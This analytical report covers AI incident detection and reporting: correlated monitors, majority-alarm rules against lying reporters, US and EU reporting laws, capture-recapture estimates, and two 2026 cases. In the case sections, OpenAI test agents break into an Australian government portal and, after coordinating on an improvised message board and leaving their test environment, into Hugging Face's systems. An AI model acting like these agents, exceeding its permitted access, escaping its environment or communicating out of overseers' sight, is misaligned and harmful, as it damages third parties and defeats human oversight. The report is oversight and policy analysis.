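A participant with poor detection can improve quickly by buying a good monitor, and several weak participants may well choose the same one. In the group of five, participants A to E detect 90%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10% of problems. The table shows what happens if C, D and E buy A's monitor, assuming that copies of a monitor miss exactly the same problems and different monitors err independently.

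| Arrangement | Average detection rate | Lowest detection rate | Problems all five miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their own monitor | 54% | 10% | 0.5% |
| C, D and E switch to A's monitor | 88% | 80% | 2.0% |
| C, D and E switch to a different monitor that detects 90% | 88% | 80% | 0.2% |
| C, D and E add A's monitor and keep their own | 90% | 80% | 0.5% |

When C, D and E switch to A's monitor, the average detection rate rises from 54% to 88%, but the group as a whole misses four times as many problems. C, D and E used to catch about three quarters of the problems that A and B missed, and now they catch none. If they also keep their old monitors, the group still catches everything it caught before.

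Whether the switch is a mistake depends on the composition rule. If each participant watches a separate fifth of the activity, nobody was checking anyone else's share before the switch, and the switch is a large improvement. The group now detects 90% of problems in E's fifth, up from 10%. The remaining risk is that one kind of problem goes undetected in four of the five shares at once.

In the worst case, copies miss exactly the same problems. But when Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed, they found an error correlation of about 0.36 to 0.39, well short of 1. Buyers may also set different alarm thresholds or give the monitor different logs. However, buyers who want the most accurate product will tend to choose from the most capable models, whose errors overlap most.

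A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues is a rough analogy for many organisations that rely on similar models. Each of 20 firms ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' decisions had been independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the share wrongly rejected by every firm was below 20%.

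The monitor may also share faults with the agent it watches. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Bisconti and colleagues argue that AI supervisors built on the same foundation as the agents below them can inherit their biases, but they offer no experiment. A developer that monitors its agent with another copy of the same model should therefore expect the monitor to miss some of the agent's mistakes.

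Developers could reduce this overlap by choosing monitors that depend on different evidence. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail together. The UK institute's study also advises developers to keep the most informative sources of evidence out of training, so that they can check the model using evidence that training has not shaped. These held-out sources should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources used in training.

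### When a weak member joins the group

So far, participants have reported separately. If they discuss a case first, a weak participant may learn from the others or mislead them. Experiments with groups of language models have found both effects.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had models of different ability debate their answers. In some settings, accuracy fell as the debate went on, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. They warn that debate can do harm when models have neither the incentive nor the ability to resist persuasive but wrong arguments. Having a majority of stronger models therefore doesn't guarantee that a group will correct its weakest member.

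*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) is more encouraging. It separates what a model's peers offer from what the model accepts, and compares mixed groups with groups of copies of one model. In most of the pairings it tested, models accepted helpful contributions more than harmful ones. The effect of adding a weak member therefore depends on both how often it is wrong and how well the others judge its arguments.

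Mixing models can also help an organisation avoid the worst results when it doesn't know which model is best. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) set up debates between three small models. In two sets of tests, mixed groups averaged 72.9% and 61.9%. The best single-model groups averaged 72.9% and 62.6%, and the worst averaged 63.6% and 29.3%. An organisation that already knows which model is best therefore gains little by mixing.

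How members are organized to check each other's work also matters. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) introduced errors into the work of some agents in six systems, across four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that could also consult each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two structures without that hierarchy. In the best case, letting agents challenge each other's output, or adding an inspector to review and correct messages, recovered 96.4% of the errors. The models tested are now two years old.

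A weak model can improve a stronger one without any discussion between them. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, exceeding the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models gained more when their initial mistakes differed from those of the smaller models.

These results favour having a central collector ask every participant for a separate report before any discussion. The collector then has a record of what each one noticed and can tell whether later agreement came from new evidence or from one participant persuading the rest.

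### Missing a problem and lying about it

A participant that misses a problem and one that hides it both send the collector no alarm, but they call for different precautions. Misses tend to recur at a fairly steady rate, which a collector can estimate from past cases and planted tests. A participant that lies, such as a hosting company protecting its largest customer, can report accurately for years and then hide the one problem it wants kept secret, so a good record is weak evidence against lying. It can also report a problem that doesn't exist. An honest participant belongs in the same category as a lying one if somebody else has taken over its monitor, because its reports may then contain anything.

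A collector can protect itself by requiring several matching alarms. Suppose *n* participants watch the same activity, up to *f* of them may lie, and up to *w* honest ones may miss a given problem. The number of participants the collector needs follows in three steps.

1. The liars can produce at most *f* false alarms. If the collector waits for *f* + 1 matching alarms, at least one must come from an honest participant.
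2. When a real problem occurs, the liars may all stay silent and *w* honest participants may miss it. That leaves at least *n* − *f* − *w* alarms.
3. The alarm is therefore sure to be raised only if *n* − *f* − *w* is at least *f* + 1, which means that *n* must be at least 2*f* + *w* + 1.

If one participant may lie and two others may miss the problem, the collector must wait for two alarms and needs five participants. When the liar stays silent and two others miss the problem, the remaining two raise the alarm. With four participants, only one would raise it, and the collector could not tell that alarm from a lie.

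No other way of counting the reports avoids this. Suppose there are only 2*f* + *w* participants and *f* of them raise an alarm. Those *f* could all be liars, with no real problem. Or they could all be honest, while *f* liars stay silent and *w* honest participants miss the problem. The collector receives identical reports in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must get one of them wrong. To do better, the collector needs evidence it can check, such as the original logs.

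Honest participants can also be mistaken. If up to *e* of them may raise the same false alarm, the collector has to wait for *f* + *e* + 1 alarms and needs 2*f* + *w* + *e* + 1 participants. In the example, allowing for one such false alarm would raise the requirement from five participants to six.

A better-known formula requires 3*f* + 1 participants, but it applies to a different problem, *Byzantine agreement*, in which there is no trusted collector. The participants have to reach the same decision by exchanging messages, and a liar may tell each of them something different. Nagaraj and Lee cite the 1982 result by Lamport and colleagues that this is possible only if fewer than a third are faulty, or fewer than half if messages are authenticated and everyone can communicate directly. For one liar, the basic version requires four participants rather than the five needed here, because it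 doesn't account for honest participants who fail to notice the problem.

Protecting against liars reduces detection even when nobody lies. Participants A to E, with their own monitors and independent errors, detect 99.5% of problems if one alarm is enough, but 91.9% if the collector waits for two. Under the two-alarm rule, a liar who stays silent lowers detection to 91.1% if it is E and to 64.5% if it is A. The guarantee for five participants doesn't cover these failures, because more than two honest participants can miss the same problem when several are weak. Nagaraj and Lee describe a similar drawback for numerical readings. A collector can limit the influence of liars by using the median instead of the average, but this raises the variance of the estimate by about 57% when there are many honest monitors with normally distributed errors.

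Sharing a monitor makes both missed problems and false reports worse. A shared blind spot can make every honest participant miss the same problem, and then no number of participants is enough. If C, D and E use the same supplier, an attacker who takes control of its product can make all three send false reports. With two possible misses, the formula then requires nine participants instead of five. If the collector can identify which participants share a supplier, it can count their matching alarms as one, and five separate sources are again enough.

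## What silence from a weak participant means

A participant may raise no alarm because there is no problem, because it missed the problem, or because it is hiding it. If a retailer tells a regulator that its AI agents caused no incidents last year, the agents may have behaved well. They may also have caused incidents that the retailer never noticed, such as flooding a shop with requests when the shop could not find out whose agent it was and so could not complain to the retailer. Or a manager may have read a shop's complaint and decided not to pass it on.

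Silence can mislead a regulator even when every participant reports honestly. In the hypothetical energy market that Reid and colleagues describe, every owner could truthfully report no problem while prices kept cycling.

### How much a quiet year proves

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = incidents × share noticed × share of those reported

A firm that files ten reports may have had ten incidents, noticed them all and reported them all. It may also have had 100 incidents and noticed only ten, or noticed 20 and withheld half.

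A year without reports is strong evidence of few incidents if the participant notices most problems, but almost no evidence if it rarely notices them. Suppose participants A and E report everything they notice. A notices 90% of problems, so it would miss a single incident 10% of the time and both of two incidents only 1% of the time. Its silence therefore makes more than one incident unlikely. E notices 10% of problems, so it would miss all of 28 incidents about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸). Its silence is compatible with anything from no incidents to a couple of dozen.

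These figures hold only if each incident is equally easy to notice. They also depend on participants' willingness to report. If A reported only a tenth of what it noticed, its silence would be no better evidence than E's that nothing had happened.

### A league table that ranks firms the wrong way round

Suppose two firms run similar numbers of AI agents, and both report every incident they notice.

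| | Firm X | Firm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 20 |
| Share noticed | 10% | 90% |
| Reports | 10 | 18 |
| Incidents that the firm missed | 90 | 2 |

Ranking the firms by reports puts Firm X ahead of Firm Y, although Firm X had five times as many incidents. A regulator that used the ranking to plan inspections would visit Firm Y, which has two unknown incidents, and skip Firm X, which has 90.

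The table also makes firms look worse when they improve their monitoring. If Firm X raises its detection rate from 10% to 50%, its reports rise from 10 to 50 and it appears five times as dangerous. Even if it then uses those reports to halve its incidents, it will still report 25 the next year. It would have to cut incidents by 80% to get back to 10 reports. Firm Y could take first place by letting its detection rate fall to 40%, which would leave it with 8 reports.

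*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that firms already underinvest in preparing for failures. A low rank in a league table would give them another reason not to spend on monitoring.

Dividing each firm's reports by its detection rate gives the right answer, 100 incidents for Firm X and 20 for Firm Y. But this correction works worst for weak participants. If the regulator knows only that Firm X notices between 5% and 20% of incidents, the true number could be from 50 to 200. For Firm Y, a detection rate between 85% and 95% gives 19 to 21 incidents.

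### What the law requires in late 2026

Most AI incident-reporting rules count the deadline from when a company learns of an incident, so a company that never learns of one has no deadline.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must report serious incidents to the authority of the state where they occurred. The provider can file an incomplete report first and must then investigate. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the article may have little practical effect before then.

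Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have separate duties and report to the Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The provider then updates its report every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

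California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports under the two laws go to California's Office of Emergency Services and to a new New York office called DIGIT. SB 53 also lets members of the public file reports, according to its text on the legal database Counsel Stack, and New York will do the same.

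The OECD's common reporting framework is a voluntary format for describing incidents. It matters mainly because other rules may adopt it. For example, the European Commission sought to align its draft guidance on Article 73 with it.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
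| EU, models with systemic risk | Providers of the models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The provider becomes aware |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | DIGIT | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that make it reasonable to believe so |
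| OECD framework | Nobody is obliged to | No set recipient | No deadline | Nothing |

All four binding sets of rules rely on the reporter's ability to detect incidents, though to different degrees. The EU comes closest to requiring companies to look for them. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and providers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents. But neither duty sets a minimum detection rate, so a provider could follow its monitoring plan carefully and still miss most incidents.

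SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to report an incident it has discovered. Large developers must publish how they manage safety incidents, but the reporting duty gives them no reason to discover more. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that New York's wording is stricter: the 72 hours can start before a company has reached a conclusion, if it already knows facts that reasonably point to an incident. This makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting what it sees in suspicious logs, but has no effect on one that never collected them.

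OpenAI has asked California to address this directly by having SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A report that California's governor released in November 2026 recommends shortening the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A shorter deadline would bring known incidents to the state sooner, but it would not reveal any that the developer had missed.

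### Incidents below the threshold

A company may also notice an incident and have no duty to report it. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August 2026 that the intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI and outside investigators published the details anyway.

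The threshold is high because the law covers mainly incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. It defines such a risk partly by scale, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One important exception is that a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its safety controls, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The November recommendations would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), but they are not yet law.

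Europe's threshold is less certain. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticized the AI Act's definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are vague or undefined. Two equally honest firms could therefore interpret "serious harm to property" differently and report different numbers of incidents. The damage from the price agent that slowed a shop's website would probably fall below the threshold everywhere, and only the shop saw that damage, which it has no duty to report.

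None of these regimes appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), and New York's reporting duty begins the same day. A low number in the California summary would be hard to interpret. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. If they all fell below the threshold, as the Hugging Face attack did, the summary could omit them all and still be accurate.

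California must also anonymise and combine the figures before publishing them. This prevents anyone from using them to make a misleading ranking of developers, but it also hides which developers reported nothing.

### How much goes unreported in medicine

Medicine has decades of experience with this problem. Doctors and others report suspected side effects of drugs to national authorities, and researchers can check how many go unreported by comparing those reports with close studies of patients or medical records.

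*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In general practice, more serious side effects were reported more often, with a median of 80% unreported compared with 95% for all side effects. In hospitals, the median remained about 95% even for serious ones.

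At the median rate of under-reporting, each report stands for about 17 side effects. If 82% of side effects go unreported, each report stands for between five and six, and if 98% do, it stands for 50. A regulator therefore can't get an accurate total for a particular drug or hospital by multiplying its count by 17. Regulators can still use reports to discover a new side effect, which may take only a few good descriptions, but they need other evidence to work out how common it is.

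Drug reporting is an analogy, and nobody has measured the equivalent rate for AI. AI reporting could be better, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a few large companies that keep detailed logs, whereas drug reporting relies on huge numbers of busy clinicians. It could also be worse, because a shop harmed by an AI agent may not know which company to contact, whereas a patient with a side effect usually goes to the doctor who prescribed the drug.

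### Returns, tests and inspections

The simplest way to make silence more informative is to require firms to file regular reports, even if only to state that they have had no incidents. The regulator can then distinguish a firm with no incidents from one that has forgotten its duty or lost its only compliance officer. Hiding an incident also becomes riskier, because the firm has to make a false statement instead of saying nothing.

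But a firm that notices nothing can honestly file such a return every month. The return is more useful if it also says how many sessions the firm monitored, how many alerts there were and how many of those someone investigated. Zero incidents means much more if the firm monitored 50,000 sessions than if it monitored none. Returns can also become a formality. Mengesha warns that without continuous investment, monitoring decays into periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

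Planted test cases, such as the staged flood at a mock shop, can show whether a firm would have noticed an incident. Suppose Firm X has reported ten real incidents, and testers plant 20 problems in its traffic, of which it reports two. Its detection rate is probably low, so the ten real reports should not reassure anyone. But 20 test cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 30%, so there could be anywhere from about 33 to 360 real incidents.

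If staff can't tell the planted problems from real ones, the test measures willingness to report as well as detection. If they can, a dishonest firm will report every planted problem, since those reports do it no harm, and continue to hide its real incidents.

Random outside inspection can uncover both missed and hidden incidents, because it doesn't depend on what the firm chooses to report. But incidents are rare. If Firm X's 100 incidents are spread over a million sessions, a random sample of 10,000 sessions will contain one on average, and 37% of such samples will contain none. The inspectors also need access to logs that show the incidents, and must be able to recognise them.

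They also need to be independent. Illinois will require independent safety compliance audits from 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But a developer can comply with its procedures and still miss incidents. CalMatters quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who told a California hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs. The November recommendations suggest that the state could assign evaluations to auditors, so companies no longer choose who checks them.

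When a company deliberately hides an incident, the best source may be an employee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law's reporting duties are legally binding, so whistleblower protections can apply when a company breaks them. But employees can't reveal an incident that nobody in the company noticed.

### Estimating what nobody reported

*Capture-recapture* estimates how many incidents two sources both missed. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second group and count the marked ones. If a tenth of the second group is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

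Suppose Firm X reports 10 incidents, outside investigators find 20, and two incidents are on both lists. The firm reported two of the 20 incidents that the investigators found, which suggests that it reports about 10% of all incidents. Its 10 reports then imply about 100 incidents:

estimated total = (own reports × outside findings) / overlap = (10 × 20) / 2 = 100

The two lists contain 28 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that 72 others are on neither list.

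The estimate is very uncertain because the overlap is so small. If one more incident had appeared on both lists, the estimate would have been 67, and if one fewer had, it would have been 200. Douglas Chapman's standard correction for small samples adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives (11 × 21) / 3 − 1 = 76.

The method also assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. That is often false, because some incidents are easier to notice than others. Suppose Firm X really had 100 incidents, of which 20 were conspicuous and 80 were subtle.

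| | Conspicuous (20) | Subtle (80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm reports | 40%, or 8 | 2.5%, or 2 | 10 |
| Investigators find | 60%, or 12 | 10%, or 8 | 20 |
| Expected on both lists | 4.8 | 0.2 | 5 |

The lists are as long as before, but the expected overlap is now five, because both sources tend to find the same conspicuous incidents. The estimate falls to (10 × 20) / 5 = 40, less than half the true number.

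A complete blind spot is worse because it doesn't change the numbers. If there were another 50 or even 500 incidents that neither source could detect, both lists and their overlap would stay the same, and so would the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the firm and the investigators watch different parts of the system, because few incidents will appear on both lists. It also happens if nobody realises that two reports describe the same incident. A developer might record "unusual traffic from one account" while the shop records "website down on Tuesday night", with nothing to connect them.

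California's Office of Emergency Services could try this method, since it receives reports from both developers and the public, though it is only required to review the developers' reports. Outsiders can't do the calculation, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the annual summary won't identify individual incidents. Even with full access, the estimate would probably be too low, because members of the public are most likely to report incidents already in the news, which developers will usually know about too. A third list, such as findings from random inspections, would help the state check whether the first two tend to include the same incidents. This list would improve the estimate most if inspectors could see logs that neither developers nor the public normally examine.

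## From warning to action: two incidents of 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into an Australian government website and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The published records of both incidents give dates for most of the steps between the problem and the remedy, so we can work out which steps took longest and who was responsible for them.

### Response time as a sum of delays

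*Response time* is the time between the start of a problem and the moment someone stops it. It is the sum of the delays at each step:

response time = time to notice + time to report + time to read and judge + time to act

Suppose the online shop notices the flood of requests from the price agent within 3 minutes and spends 4 hours finding out whom to contact. Its message then sits unread in the developer's inbox for 48 hours, and the developer takes 20 minutes to suspend the account. The response time is 52 hours and 23 minutes, and the wait in the inbox accounts for 92% of it. Halving that wait would end the flood a day sooner, whereas halving the shop's detection time would end it a minute and a half sooner.

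Delays add up along each route from problem to remedy, but there may be several routes, and the fastest sets the response time, as under the best-shot rule. If the retailer sees an unusually large bill and switches the agent off after 30 hours, the flood ends then, whether or not the developer has read its messages. Where there is only one route, any participant on it can delay the response, even a strong one.

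### The 7-1-7 target

Public health officials use a similar calculation for disease outbreaks. Under the 7-1-7 target, which researchers proposed in 2021, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days after it emerges, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. These actions include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and setting up a way to coordinate the response. A study of Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, reports that the World Health Organization has since adopted the target in its programme of work.

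*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the 7-1-7 target to 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022.

| Step | Target | Median | Range | Events that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 0–157 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 0–24 days | 71% |
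| Early response | 7 days | 8 days | 0–72 days | 49% |
| All three | | | | 27% |

Each median is close to its target or better, but only 27% of the 41 events met all three targets, because different events ran late at different steps. If success at each step were independent of success at the others, we would expect about 19% of events to meet all three. The higher figure may mean that countries handled some events well throughout, but with so few events the difference could be due to chance.

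Performance at one step was a poor guide to performance at another. Officials detected four of the five outbreaks from contaminated food or water within a week, but did not complete the early response on time for any of them. For diseases spread by insects and other carriers, they detected only one outbreak in five on time but completed the early response on time for four in five. It was also much easier to start a response than to complete it. Officials took a first step within a day of notification in 80% of events.

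The delays arose in different organisations too. Bochner and colleagues asked officials what had slowed them down. Of the obstacles to detection, 61% were in communities or health facilities, where the most common was health workers not suspecting the disease. Obstacles to notification were most often at an intermediate level, such as a district or state office. A national ministry that improved only its own emergency team would have left most of these obstacles in place.

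The countries chose which events to include and favoured those with available records, so the percentages do not describe outbreaks in general. The comparison with AI is also loose. An outbreak has an authority responsible for receiving the notification, but a shop with a runaway agent on its website may not know whom to tell. An agent can also do in minutes what takes a disease weeks, so a total target of 15 days would be far too slow for many AI incidents. The definitions are more useful than the targets. 7-1-7 counts an event as detected on the date when anyone first records it, even if that person does not tell anybody or realise how serious it is.

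### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

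Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
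| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
| 14 September | The team begins checking whether the vulnerability is real | 87 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and other senior offices learn of the incident | 92 |

(The outlet's first report, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, gave the date of access as 18 June, which it still was in California.)

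OpenAI took about 54 days to discover the incident and another 29 to notify the agency. It may have recorded the incident somewhat before 12 August, which would make discovery faster and notification slower, but the total would still be 83 days. Those 83 days were about 90% of the time between the access and the day senior officials learned of it.

Most of the delay therefore arose at OpenAI, which knew far more about the agent and had far better access to its records. Services Australia had noticed nothing, so it could not shorten those 83 days, and any response depended on OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked some of the agent's requests, so the agency's own records probably contained some evidence of the visit, but nobody recognised it as a sign of a problem.

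A faster response from the agency would have made little difference. If Services Australia had read the email immediately and confirmed the vulnerability the same day, confirmation would have come 83 days after the access instead of 88. If OpenAI had sent the email a day after recording the incident, and the agency had taken as long as it did to respond, confirmation would have come after 60 days.

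OpenAI also discovered the incident partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. After that attack became public in July, the company began reviewing what its models had done, and the review eventually covered billions of evaluation and training runs. It started roughly a month after the agent entered the portal. If the agents had not attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI might have discovered the Medicare incident much later or never.

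OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a search through billions of runs will produce false matches. But once Services Australia knew where to look, it confirmed the vulnerability in five days, including a weekend. An early, incomplete warning would have let the agency check its server while OpenAI examined its logs.

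The agent had finished its work long before, so nobody needed to stop it. The danger was that someone else would find the same weakness while the agency was unaware of it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that home affairs minister Tony Burke said the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even the shortest delays in this case were long by that measure.

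### How the warning travelled

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, but its staff checked this mailbox only once a day and found the email after 35 and a half hours. Daily checks should have found it within about 24 hours, so Thursday's check probably missed the email or did not take place.

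The email described a "security vulnerability", the usual subject of messages to that mailbox. More unusually, an AI agent had already used the vulnerability without permission. An employee sorting tip-offs may well treat a flaw that someone has found as less urgent than an intrusion that has already happened. OpenAI offered to brief the agency and supply evidence, but it did so in the same unread message.

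OpenAI had a chance to warn the Australian government more directly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Marles about a week before the email, when the incident had been in the company's records for around three weeks. Altman may not have known about the incident. If so, someone at OpenAI would have had to tell him before he could tell Marles.

Escalation inside the government was also slow. News of the email took nine days to reach some offices, including the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose specialists could have helped to judge what the agent had done. Services Australia had confirmed the vulnerability four days earlier. The police still had not received a report in November. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported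 a crime, although the prime minister had by then discussed the incident in public.

IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes an audit which found that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Its performance had begun to improve, and assessing a breach of personal data is a different job from testing a server for a flaw. A regulator that used the audit to predict how the agency would respond to a vulnerability report would have been too pessimistic about the technical work, although it might have expected a problem like the unread email.

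The government's own review could have explained these delays, but its findings are not public. On 10 November, the government released and accepted all 18 recommendations but withheld the report itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Services Australia helped carry out the review, so it was involved in assessing its own response. The recommendations include considering mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they set no reporting rule or start date.

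For now, the released correspondence is the best evidence about the government's side. It gives exact times for the email and its discovery, but it doesn't show why OpenAI needed 29 days.

### Hugging Face: three early signals

The Hugging Face case began with the opposite problem. OpenAI received signs of trouble weeks before the attack and responded to some of them, but did not prevent the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following sequence, in UTC. The second column adds what Hugging Face disclosed.

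| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | |
| 5 July | Another alert leads responders to a compromised internal service, which they take offline | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | |
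| 11–13 July | | OpenAI's agents break into part of the company's production systems |
| 16 July | | The company announces that it has detected and contained an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 leads staff to begin stopping the runs at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | Staff find evidence that links their agents to the intrusion | The company confirms matching evidence |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. Responders correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using a message board and moving around the internal network, but they did not treat this as a reason to stop the evaluation. This may be because the evaluation measured hacking ability, so activity that would be alarming elsewhere looked like the test working as intended.

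OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that a stop was not required, which leaves open who could have ordered one. As part of its planned improvements, the company is now defining which behaviour requires escalation and who may pause or terminate an activity, which suggests that neither was clear at the time. If so, the confusion arose inside a single company that owned the agents, the computers and the monitoring tool.

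OpenAI acted on 5 July, after a shared internal service failed under the agents' activity and responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the software flaw to its maker on 6 July. This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a broken service, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the significance of the message board or the agents' cooperation. The company repaired the service and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again within about a day.

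Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI interrupted the agents' activity a week later, and the attack still followed. An earlier stop would have helped only if staff had used the time to find out why the agents were cooperating and trying to leave their test environment. Otherwise, the company might have repaired one weakness and started another run, as it did in July.

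The team that had seen the message board in May had some of the missing information. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI reports that its incident leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' communication on 5 July, about 40 days later. Both can be true, because an employee can know something that the people in charge of responding do not. Under the 7-1-7 definitions, OpenAI would have met the detection target in May and missed the notification target by more than a month.

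OpenAI concludes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that the company wrote "could" rather than "should", and argues that nobody can dismiss models messaging each other or reaching the internet. The criticism is fair for agents that were supposed to be isolated, but it does not show which employee had enough information to see the whole pattern, or whether that person could have stopped the evaluations.

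### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing about these earlier signals. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and a combination of those signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced credentials. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that its weekend response had been slower than it wanted.

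The company also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to a model with downloadable weights, which it ran on its own computers. Developers' safeguards had made it harder for the company to respond to an attack by a developer's agents, which were running without those safeguards. A victim with less expertise or fewer computers might not have been able to switch models.

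Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but it could not switch them off and did not know whose they were. It therefore couldn't warn their developer privately, so it told law enforcement and published an account of the attack. The account reached OpenAI, which at first responded as a customer rather than as the agents' developer. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

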